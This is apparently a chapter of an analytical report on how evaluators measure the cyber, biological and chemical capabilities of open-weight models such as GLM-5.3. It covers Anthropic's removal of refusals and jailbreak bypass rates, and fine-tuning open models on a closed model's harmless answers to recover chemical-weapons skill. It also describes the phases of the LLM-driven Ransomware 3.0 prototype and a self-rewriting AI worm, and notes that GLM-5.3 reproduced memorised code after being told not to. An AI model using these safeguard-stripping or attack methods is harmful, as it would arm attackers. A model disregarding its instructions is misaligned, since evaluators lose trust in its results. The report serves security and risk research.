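Z.ai's model card *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all of its improvement came from further training. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 exploit-building tasks, it solved 130 in six hours, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2. Evaluators who tested GLM-5.2 in July could not have seen that further training would soon more than double these scores. However, few attackers could afford training on Z.ai's scale.

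Z.ai calls the new ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. But Axios reports that the company specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments, so the company must have expected some improvement.

The gap between GLM-5.3 and closed models depends on which part of an attack a test covers. On CyberGym, which tests how well models find known vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly ahead of the best closed model in Z.ai's comparison. On ExploitGym, which tests whether models can turn a flaw into a working attack, the best closed model solved 293 tasks in six hours, more than twice as many as GLM-5.3.

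Tests of complete attacks gave similar results in October. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once and refused none. This was Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten scenarios on a somewhat different test.

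Irregular also found that remembered code may have inflated some high scores. In one test, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source programs. Code it remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, but this would not help it find a flaw that was already in the original. Cutting off internet access doesn't stop a model from using remembered code, and GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular explicitly told it not to. Irregular has seen closed models rely on remembered code too, so the problem affects both sides of the comparison between open-weight and closed models.

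### Anthropic's tests with and without a human researcher

On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) published Anthropic's own evaluation in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Anthropic's researchers were particularly interested in complete exploits. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) had explained that the company was most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into building blocks and combine them into whole attacks.

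GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench (12%), and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (14%). The difference could easily be due to chance. These rates are lower than the ExploitBench scores above because those scores include credit for partial progress. The benchmark has 41 flaws, so 410 attempts is an average of ten per flaw, but it is unclear from the totals whether a model exploited a few flaws every time or many of them occasionally.

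Anthropic's internal test gave models 100 randomly chosen tasks that required taking full control of how an open-source program ran. According to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved none. Mythos Preview succeeded on 6%. Vonk (2026) explains in *Open weights, no brakes* that Anthropic took this as a sign that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold. Four successes are weak evidence for that. If GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 were equally good, and four tasks were each solved by only one of them, GLM-5.3 would be the one to solve all four by chance one time in 16. The jump in GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score makes a real improvement much more likely than this test alone does.

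An Anthropic researcher also worked with the model directly, setting it to work for a day on a popular browser running on the researcher's own machine and giving it less than an hour of attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Because nobody had published these flaws, the model is less likely to have relied on remembered answers than in a benchmark. In another trial, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned two publicly known flaws into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of model work, and cost $20.40.

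These trials resemble a real attacker's composed system more closely because they include a human operator, but they are also harder to generalise from. The operators were professional security researchers who could choose a promising target and recognise useful progress. A novice might have needed far more than an hour or made no progress. No one reported a matching trial in which the same researcher worked without GLM-5.3 or with an older model, so the results do not measure uplift. The $20.40 covers the cost of using the model but not the researcher's pay, and a single success does not show how many attempts would fail.

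### What it cost to remove the refusals

In its original form, GLM-5.3 refused most openly harmful requests. According to DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, Çinli yapay zekâ GLM-5.3 konusunda uyardı*, Anthropic's researchers reduced its refusal rate from over 90% to 3% with about $4,400 of computing, despite having no experience with the method. Vonk gives the cost as about $1,200. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* puts the remaining refusal rate at 6%, and at 14% for the Flash version. The reports may describe different runs or sets of requests, but both cost figures are less than 1% of the million dollars or more that OpenAI had assumed for its attacker. The modified model could still do most of its normal work.

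Many attackers would not have to pay that. DonanımHaber notes that other people had already posted versions without safeguards online. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got around the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and at least two of these techniques left the weights unchanged. In Irregular's scenarios, the unmodified model refused nothing. Tests that use openly malicious questions may therefore overstate how well a model is protected, because it may not refuse an attacker who presents the same work as ordinary security research.

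The cost of running the model is a bigger obstacle. Tom's Hardware points out that a modified GLM-5.3 needs enormous computing power to run at a useful speed. That would stop somebody with only a home computer, but an attacker can rent the hardware. AISI estimates that 100 million tokens with GLM-5.2 cost $46, which suggests that a long attack is affordable at commercial rates.

### Different set-ups and different interests

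Anthropic was testing a competitor's model. As Tom's Hardware observed, it was also preparing to sell shares to the public and calling for limits on the pace of AI development, and evidence that a free rival is dangerous could help with both. But the result also went against some of Anthropic's interests, since the company had withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability and was now reporting that a model anyone could download was almost as good.

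Several organisations with different interests have used ExploitBench, which gives some protection against bias. The table shows the share of available points each model earned.

| Model | Tested by | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 21.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI / CAISI | 24 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 24.4 |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI / CAISI | 32 |
| Kimi K3 | Z.ai | 32.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 54.4 |
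| Claude Mythos Preview | CAISI | 57.2 |

The results for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 agree closely, even though Z.ai used a different scaffold and pooled results over what it calls three revisions of each task. Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.3 is also close to CAISI's for Mythos Preview, which supports Anthropic's claim that the two models are similarly good at building exploits. But both companies could benefit from a high score for GLM-5.3, Z.ai because it attracts users and Anthropic because it strengthens the case for restrictions. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if one of them had wanted a low score.

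In September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and estimated that the model was about four months behind the leading American systems. CAISI sells no models, but it has some stake in the result because it is an agency of a government that is competing with China over AI, and its reports compare American models with Chinese ones throughout. AISI has no obvious stake in which country or company leads, but its comparison predates GLM-5.3.

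Anthropic's comparison of safeguards has less independent support than its comparison of skill. Anthropic reports that the attacks that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Part of that difference arises because outsiders can alter GLM-5.3's weights but not Claude's. This helps attackers, so the comparison is fair as a measure of access, but it is less informative about how well Z.ai trained its model to refuse.

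Z.ai did not immediately respond when The Straits Times asked about Irregular's findings.

### What a lag of four to seven months means

Evaluators measure the gap in months by finding the earlier closed model that performed about as well as the open one and counting the time between the two release dates. AISI's own tests found a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, and four to seven months for those from mid-2026. CAISI estimated a lag of about four months for both GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, while Barry's analysis put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Such estimates can differ because a model can be further behind on long attacks than on short tasks, and because a few points on a benchmark can change which closed model counts as its match.

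An open-weight model can also be only a few months behind the frontier and still be much less capable. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, it was four months behind by CAISI's measure, but Mythos Preview, which already existed, scored more than two and a half times as high on ExploitBench. AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. In August, GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, but by then the best closed models had improved again. Leading American models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench in the July tests, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. None of these evaluations covers Kimi K3.1 Pro or Amazon's Ergo, which were among the leading open-weight models by December.

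AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers have similar tools without safeguards. Anthropic tried to use the lag this way when it gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to Fasano and colleagues. Defenders may have less time than the published lag, which compares models with simple scaffolds and no outside modification.

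## How are biological and chemical risks measured when the attack cannot be carried out?

When Anthropic tested GLM-5.3's hacking ability, a researcher let the model attack a browser on the researcher's own machine and checked whether the attack worked. Evaluators can also copy a computer network, break into the copy and then delete it. They cannot test biological or chemical weapons this way, because a weapon made for a test is still a weapon, and treaties and national laws forbid making one. Grading is also harder, because a program can immediately check whether a hacking agent has found a hidden string, but a laboratory procedure can look correct on paper and still fail, and testing it takes materials, equipment and often weeks.

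Most of such an attack would also happen away from the computer. Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who leads work on AI and biotechnology at RAND, describes getting information out of a model as one small step in a long process. The attacker would still have to obtain materials, make and test the weapon, and release it.

Evaluators therefore rely on proxy tasks. The table lists the main kinds, roughly from the least realistic to the most.

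| Proxy task | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Whether the model knows the facts | Whether anyone could use them |
| Troubleshooting questions | Whether it can explain why an experiment failed | Noticing and describing the problem in the first place |
| Graded plans | Whether a person or model can put many steps together | Whether the plan would work |
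| Harmless laboratory work | Whether the help is good enough to act on | Obtaining materials and making anything dangerous |
| Trials with novices | How much better people do with the model | What skilled or unusually determined people could do |

These kinds overlap because researchers can give novices any of the other tasks. A trial where novices answer questions at a computer resembles a real attack much less than one where they work in a laboratory.

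### Questions and plans

Knowledge questions are simple to mark, but many have become too easy for leading models. Intelligibberish's *AI Labs Grade Their Own Biorisk Homework* (2026) summarises a review by Epoch AI of how eight large developers test for biological risk. Leading models have largely mastered two of the three dominant tests, WMDP and LAB-Bench. LAB-Bench covers biological sequences, protocols and research tools.

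*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, RAND, 2026) also found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter more for real risks. An average score can hide such gains. Suppose every model can answer the same 80 of 100 questions, and a new model answers 15 of the remaining 20 where its predecessor answered 5. The overall score rises only from 85% to 95%, although the new model answers three times as many of the hard questions.

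The third test, SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, measures how well models can work out what has gone wrong in an experiment. Expert virologists score 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. According to The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of experts.

The format partly explains the experts' low score. Each question has several statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones. Someone who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time would get a five-statement question entirely right about 22% of the time (0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22), if the errors were independent. Judging 85% of statements correctly would double that score. A model can therefore score twice as high as the experts without knowing nearly twice as much.

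Evaluators can test whether a model helps with a whole project by asking people to plan an attack and having experts grade the plans. An early study of this kind, by RAND (2024), reported that the models available at the time did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack. The test could have missed a modest effect, and the researchers afterwards wanted a more sensitive one with more models and more people. In 2025 Anthropic ran internal trials on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons. The Counterfactual reports that Claude Opus 4 improved people's performance by a factor of 2.53, enough for the company to introduce stricter safeguards.

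### RAND's study of open-weight models

In 2026 Guerra and a team at RAND tested a few open-weight models for biological risk. Guerra described their capabilities as "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. The team also found that removing the safeguards was trivial, cheap and within reach of many capable actors.

In RAND's interview about the study, Guerra did not name the models or the tests, and the choice of tests affects what "comparable" means. If a test is too easy, an open-weight and a closed model will both score near the top even when one is much better at difficult work. Harder tests can also leave the comparison unclear. In April 2026, before GPT-5.5 was released, SecureBio tested it alongside leading open-weight and closed models. On the question-based tests, GPT-5.5 beat every expert score and always ranked first or among the top few models. Its results on multi-step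 tasks carried out by an AI agent were strong but less conclusive.

Models also differ widely in how often they refuse to begin with. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compared 52 open and closed models from ten developers. On prompts that models should not answer for the general public, the highest and lowest refusal rates were more than 90 percentage points apart.

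Guerra calls such tests "snapshots". They can suggest where a model might help an attacker, but nobody can test the whole path from first question to attack, and it is hard to find out whether a model might motivate somebody to start. Judgements about the overall risk therefore go well beyond the test results. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Guerra said that most dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed. Brent and McKelvey had argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), also published by RAND, that models could already guide a motivated user. They doubt that weapons work depends as heavily on tacit knowledge as many evaluators assume. Both views could be right, since a model can add to the risk without crossing a threshold.

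### Training an open model on harmless answers

An attacker might also improve an open-weight model's ability in chemistry without requesting dangerous information. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*. They took open-weight models whose refusals had already been removed and trained them on the answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model, gave to harmless questions from a neighbouring field. They then gave the trained models eight tasks about chemical weapons.

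Here the attacker needs the closed model only to train the open-weight model, whereas in the attack that Jones and colleagues studied, the attacker consults the closed model while carrying out the harmful task. After training, the open-weight model works alone, so the closed model's provider has no further queries to monitor.

Kaunismaa and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the two models the training had closed:

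Gap recovered = (F − W) / (S − W)

W is the open-weight model's score before training, F is its score afterwards, and S is the score of the closed model with its safeguards bypassed. If these scores were 1.0, 2.0 and 3.5, the training would have recovered 1.0 / 2.5, or 40%, of the gap between W and S.

Llama 3.3 70B recovered 38.8%, the most of the four open-weight models, and the smallest model recovered 24.7%. Training the models on their own text or on chemistry textbooks, in roughly similar amounts, helped little and lowered some scores, so the gain did depend on the closed model. Training on Claude's answers about more distant sciences also helped much less, although the style was similar, which suggests that Llama had learned some chemistry and was not just imitating a better writer.

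With answers from a newer closed model, Claude 4 Opus, Llama recovered 71.1% of the gap between itself and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it had closed less of the gap to Claude 4 Opus. The percentages also don't measure how close a model is to giving instructions that work, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers define the top of the scale and may themselves contain an error that would ruin the product.

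Safeguards reduced the gain but did not remove it. Training on openly harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered 50.9% of the gap, while training on its harmless answers recovered 33.7%. The researchers also tried a closed model with an experimental filter, which blocked 99.92% of their original questions even though these were harmless. A different set of harmless questions got through, and training on the answers recovered 49.0% of the gap, about as much as training on answers from an unfiltered model.

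Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, and today's stronger open-weight models may gain less from a closed model's answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence that harmless answers can improve performance on harmful tasks than of how large the improvement would be today.

### How a checklist missed fatal errors

Llama's gain depended heavily on how the researchers marked the answers. They first used a checklist from earlier work, which counts how many expected technical details, such as temperatures and reagents, appear in an answer. By this method, Llama recovered 61.5% of the gap instead of 38.8%. But an answer can include nearly all the details and still be useless, because it loses only one point for a wrong solvent that may ruin the whole procedure, and it can list the steps in an impossible order without losing any.

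Kaunismaa and colleagues developed an alternative called anchored comparison. A language model compares each answer with a reference answer, the anchor, on three or four parts of the task. It considers accuracy, detail and whether the steps fit together, and it can penalise a fatal error more than a trivial one. The anchor doesn't have to be correct, because it serves only as a common point of comparison. Scores run from 0 to 8, and a 4 means the answer is as good as the anchor.

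To compare the two methods, the researchers had GPT-4.1 insert realistic mistakes into good answers. The checklist score dropped for only 10.5% of the mistakes, and the anchored score for 50.9%. The researchers also used both methods to score harmless procedures from a chemistry journal, which experts had vetted before publication. These contained about 40% of the details on the checklists, no more than Llama's answers, while Claude's contained 82%. A high checklist score may partly reflect resemblance to the models used to make the checklists, because a version of Claude had supplied the material for the original ones and the researchers built the new ones from models' answers too. Under anchored comparison, the published procedures scored 4.6, Claude 2.6 and Llama 0.8.

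Human experts on chemical weapons then compared 120 pairs of answers to four of the eight tasks. They agreed with anchored comparison on which answer was better 88% of the time, and with the checklist 75% of the time. Always choosing the longer answer matched the experts 72% of the time. The checklist did better than that by only about four pairs, a difference that could easily be chance.

Anchored comparison is clearly better, but it still missed about half of the inserted mistakes. The experts also judged only text, so they could agree with the grader about which of two answers was better even when neither would work.

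An automated grader's agreement with experts is even weaker evidence that its marks are right if the experts have to use the same rubric. RAND's *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* reports that in early checks an automated grader matched human experts at scoring answers with the researchers' rubrics. Such a grader can save experts' time, but if a rubric leaves out a fatal error, the grader and the experts can agree on a mark that is too high.

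### Novices at a computer

A high-scoring answer doesn't show what a person could do with it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared biology novices who had AI and the internet with novices who had only the internet. Ten people without a scientific background worked through written questions for two months, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47, with scientific training and programming experience, typically did one long computer task each. The novices with AI could use several of the leading models of mid-2025.

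They were 4.16 times as accurate as the others, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the models' safeguards.

The ratio is a poor guide to how often the novices were right, because a rise from 5% to 21% and a rise from 20% to 83% are both about fourfold. Most of the tests relied on the same ten people, and some participants had experience in evaluating models or writing prompts. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which would have made them easier to beat if the novices took longer.

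The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help. The novices evidently failed to get the models' best answers, or didn't recognise good ones. Testing a model alone may therefore overestimate what a novice could achieve with it, even when the task is done entirely on a computer.

### Novices in a laboratory

The research organisation Active Site ran the largest trial so far of AI help with laboratory work from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little laboratory experience and attended up to 39 four-hour sessions (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet and 77 to use both the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters off.

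Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory, without a teacher or written instructions, and chose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The tasks were harmless versions of steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

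Nine successes were too few to settle the question. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the success rate they observed in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A new trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

Other measures were more favourable to AI. The group with AI did better at growing cells (69% against 55%), although this difference could also be due to chance, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate stages that the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI most plausibly gave a modest benefit, but it may have given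 none.

Both trials used models from the same few months, so better models don't explain why one found a fourfold effect and the other a much smaller one. A novice at a computer could submit a model's answer almost unchanged, while a novice in the laboratory had to understand the answer, notice any errors and carry out the steps by hand.

However, manual skill was not always the main obstacle. Growing cells requires clean technique and the ability to recognise healthy cells, which people usually learn from a teacher, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Both groups said YouTube was their most helpful source. Participants had much more trouble assembling DNA, which involves analysing sequences on a computer, and the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials. These results partly support Brent and McKelvey's doubts about tacit knowledge.

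The success rates are not estimates of how many novices could make a weapon, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project. But the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with AI never showed a model a picture of their work. A determined attacker might make better use of AI.

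### Do the results apply to modified models with tools?

Wallace and colleagues attempted a worst-case estimate by raising gpt-oss's biology scores, but Hong and colleagues warn against treating their own result as one or applying it to models with added tools. The models in their trial are also old. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) points out that Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag for open-weight models uses a generous definition of catching up. But even if the true lag were a year, anyone could now download a model at least as capable overall as the best ones in the trial.

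Tools could help with the DNA work that the novices struggled with. RAND's *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026) describes a test of eight AI agents on designing DNA segments, working with a DNA synthesiser and writing laboratory protocols. Performance varied, but every model designed biologically coherent segments in at least some attempts. A novice would still need a way to tell which attempts had succeeded.

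Specialised biological software might provide some of those checks if an agent can use it. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that agents could manage the first steps, which might reduce the expertise an attacker needs. RAND says the study covers only the initial stages of interaction, including choosing a suitable tool, so it does not show that agents could complete a sophisticated design.

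Some of these tools are themselves open-weight models, trained mostly on biological data, and an attacker can modify them too. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that removing selected data before training weakened the targeted abilities of protein models and left others largely intact. Further training may restore the weakened abilities. An evaluator who tests a language model together with such a tool therefore has to consider how an attacker could modify both.

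Automation could also take over some of the manual work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) includes tasks in which an agent operates a liquid-handling robot, a machine that measures and moves small amounts of fluid. It suggests limiting some of these abilities to approved users, which is impossible once the weights are public. Few novices have such a robot at home, but a person with access to a well-equipped laboratory might be able to use one.

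The bench trial therefore probably understates how much a modified model with good tools could help with the computer-based steps, but it gives little reason to expect the same gain in obtaining materials or handling them safely. It also leaves out people who already know how to work in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues note that trained users can spot wrong answers and ask better questions, so they might gain more from the same system than novices would. Neither trial measured the gain for trained users, although they start much closer to being able to carry out an attack.

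## Do evaluators need to build working attack tools?

Evaluators in biology have to stop well short of a real attack, but in cybersecurity they can build an offensive prototype, a working attack tool that shows what an attacker could do, and run it on their own machines. In August 2025, a team at New York University (NYU) did this with two open-weight models, building ransomware, which steals or locks a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money. A security company found a copy and publicly announced it before learning who had made it.

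### What Ransomware 3.0 tested

Ordinary ransomware contains attack code written in advance. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that instead contains instructions for a language model. The model writes the code during the attack, so the code differs from one victim to the next. The researchers asked whether a model could complete an attack without human help, how well it would choose targets and handle failures, and what traces it would leave for defenders.

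The attack has four phases. In the reconnaissance phase, the program identifies the type of machine it is running on and lists the files. In the leverage phase, the model picks out the sensitive files and tries to read them. In the launch phase, it chooses whether to steal, encrypt or destroy those files, then carries out that choice. In the notify phase, it writes the ransom note.

The researchers set up a personal computer, a company server and a small computer of the kind that controls industrial equipment. Each model had ten runs on each machine. Each run used a different set of 200 to 500 files, ten of which were sensitive. The table gives the percentage of successful runs on each machine, in the order listed above.

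| Phase | Task | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Describe the machine | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 90 / 90 |
| Reconnaissance | List the files | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Leverage | Pick out sensitive files | 100 / 90 / 100 | 70 / 70 / 70 |
| Leverage | Read their contents | 20 / 10 / 40 | 90 / 100 / 90 |
| Launch | Choose a form of attack | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
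| Launch | Carry it out | 70 / 90 / 100 | 50 / 80 / 90 |
| Notify | Write the ransom note | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |

The larger model did worst at reading the sensitive files, mainly because it refused. The smaller one refused much less often. OpenAI had seen no refusals when it gave gpt-oss hacking tasks, so how safe a model looks depends heavily on which part of an attack evaluators ask for. The NYU researchers did not try to bypass the refusals with jailbreaks or retraining.

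Some of the high scores overstate how well the models did. Raz and colleagues say that a run succeeded at picking out sensitive files only if the model found all ten. But the larger model found 69% of them on average, and only 48% on the controller, so the scores of 90% and 100% must reflect a looser standard. The smaller model's encryption code executed successfully in eight runs on the server but followed the specified method in only one. A criminal could adjust for most of the mistakes when unlocking the files, but in rare cases the files might be easy to unlock without paying or impossible to recover.

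The prototype also leaves out much of a real attack. The researchers assumed that the program was already on the victim's machine and could contact a model over the internet. The program did not break in, gain higher privileges, evade security software or spread to other machines, which are the stages where many defences act.

The model ran on a separate computer with two data-centre chips. *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (2026) points out that models of this size need server-class hardware, so malware cannot realistically carry one onto an ordinary victim's machine. An attacker can run the model on a rented server, but then the malware stops working if a defender cuts the connection to it.

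### How a test upload became news

During final tests, the NYU team uploaded the program to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus products. Researchers at the security company ESET found it there. On 26 August 2025 they announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware and named it PromptLock.

ESET (2025) said that it had not seen PromptLock in any actual attack and thought it was a proof of concept or unfinished work. The program's payment address supported this view. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2025), it belonged to Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous creator of Bitcoin, so a ransom would never have reached the attacker. But ESET knew nothing about the program's origin except that someone in the United States had uploaded it.

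The NYU researchers then contacted ESET, which added a correction, dated 3 September, to its report. That was eight days after the announcement, although NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says that ESET learned PromptLock was NYU's work after two days. ESET accepted that PromptLock was a prototype but still described the samples as the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

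The ransomware prototype seems to have harmed nobody. OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, classes the case as a hazard rather than an incident. But the researchers had lost some control over their work. They write in their paper that they released no usable samples, yet ESET listed seven samples, for Windows and Linux. Both statements can be true if the program works only in the laboratory, as NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* maintains.

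The episode also shows how hard it is to judge such a program by inspecting it. ESET thought the program's makers had not yet added the ability to destroy files, but file destruction worked in 19 of 20 runs in the NYU experiments. The uploaded version may have been incomplete, or ESET may have missed the function because the model writes the destructive code only during an attack.

### The case for prototypes

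The argument for building prototypes rests on three premises, and the evidence for them is uneven.

**Parts that work alone may fail together.** An attack can also succeed when one of its parts fails, as one run on the company server illustrates. Multiplying the larger model's success rates for the server predicts that only 8% of runs would complete every task. Leaving out the task that the model usually refused raises the prediction to 81%. To choose between these figures, an evaluator needs to know whether the attack can work without that task. In the run that the researchers recorded in detail, the model refused to read the files, but the program moved on and encrypted nine of the ten, and the refusal only made the ransom note less personal.

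A second prototype, described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), provides stronger evidence. It is a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025, which fits on a single data-centre chip, to work out how to attack each machine. The researchers, at the University of Toronto and other institutions, released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, for seven days each time.

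Individual attempts to take over a machine succeeded 44% of the time, and the worm then copied itself onto 88% of the machines it had taken over, so about 39% of attempts produced a new copy. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, two attempts per machine would be enough to reach 63% of the network, and five would reach 92%. After a week of retries, the worm had reached 62%, or about 20 machines. Retries helped a great deal, but attempts on some machines failed repeatedly, so an evaluator could not have predicted how far the worm would spread from the single-attempt success rate alone.

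Guan and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations, including OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, underestimated what small open-weight models can do because they used simple scaffolds or relied on further training to bring out the worst case. They have a good point about scaffolds, but their network was easier in some respects. Every machine had at least one planted flaw and could be reached from every other machine, and none ran security software. A model that does well under those conditions can still fare badly on the professional-level challenges OpenAI used.

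**Only a running system leaves traces that defenders can study.** In the recorded server run, network traffic stayed below 30 kilobytes per second, and the researchers saw none of the heavy reading and writing that often reveals ransomware. They suggest that defenders monitor access to sensitive files, plant decoys and restrict which programs can contact a language model. Other researchers have used the prototype to study how to detect such malware. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) starts from the observation that the malware has to send a victim's documents to a model before it can make intelligent use of them, which gives defenders a chance to detect it.

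However, one recorded run is weak evidence, and any ransomware that encrypted only nine files would leave few traces. Guan and colleagues found clear patterns in their worm's behaviour, but they warn that these exist partly because they chose not to hide the worm. Leaving out concealment makes a prototype safer but also makes its traces less like those of a real attack.

The worm did give defenders a useful estimate of how fast such a worm could spread. It took about five days to reach half the network because the model had to do a lot of reasoning for each machine. Traditional worms can spread much faster, so defenders might have more time to respond to this kind, at least until models become faster.

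Companies have acted on results from proxy tasks, so it is hard to argue that decision-makers generally need a working weapon to convince them. OpenAI relied on proxy tasks when it decided to release gpt-oss, and Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards after a trial in which people only planned tasks related to biological weapons. The reaction to PromptLock offers some support for the opposing view, that decision-makers discount scores on proxy tasks. Md Raz, the lead author, said in CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* that coverage spread widely because people presented the program as malware already in circulation, and he called the upload a stroke of luck. But part of that attention came from a mistake, and attention does not show that anyone changed a decision.

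### The case against

A working prototype shows that an attack is possible but does not by itself measure uplift. Raz and colleagues did not compare their prototype with ordinary ransomware. Ordinary ransomware would have done better on at least one task, encryption, because its code is finished and tested before the attack, while gpt-oss-20b wrote correct code in only one of eight cases. Any uplift from the model must come from choosing files, writing personal threats, varying the code or saving labour.

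The researchers make an economic argument for the last of these. A complete run used about 23,000 tokens, which they price at $0.70, so criminals could afford to attack victims too small to be worth a human's time. That price covers only the part of the attack that the prototype performs. Somebody still has to break in, negotiate and collect the money. Criminals can also already rent ready-made ransomware, so the prototype's cost should be compared with the rental price rather than the cost of hiring programmers.

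Failed prototypes are even harder to interpret, because each rules out only one design by one team. In 2025, gpt-oss did not complete any of OpenAI's five cyber ranges without hints. Guan and colleagues then used a small open-weight model from the same year to take over most of a network. The networks were different, but it would have been wrong to conclude from the earlier result that such models could not carry out a network attack.

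Success also depends on who builds the system. The worm repeatedly made mistakes when installing copies of itself until the researchers wrote special tools for the job, so the 88% success rate measures those tools as well as the model. Guan and colleagues argue that the scaffold limits such attacks more than the model does. If they are right, their worm is weak evidence about whether a developer should release one more model, because an attacker could put the same scaffold around an older one. It is better evidence about the danger from open-weight models as a group.

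Finally, the tool or its description may spread. Guan's worm sometimes rewrote its own code after a failed attack, so the researchers could not rely on any safety measure it could alter. They contained it with controls outside the virtual machines it ran in. They also kept the code private and cut details of the scaffold from their paper. The NYU team withheld scripts and records of its requests to the model. Withholding this material makes it harder for other researchers to check the results or design defences. Guan and colleagues are working on a way for vetted researchers to apply for access. Making or sharing an attack tool can also expose researchers to legal liability.

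### Less dangerous ways to get the same answer

Cyber ranges can test many of the same interactions as a prototype without creating a new weapon, and they give evaluators a success rate to compare across models. For example, GLM-5.2's difficulty in linking steps showed up only in tests of whole attacks.

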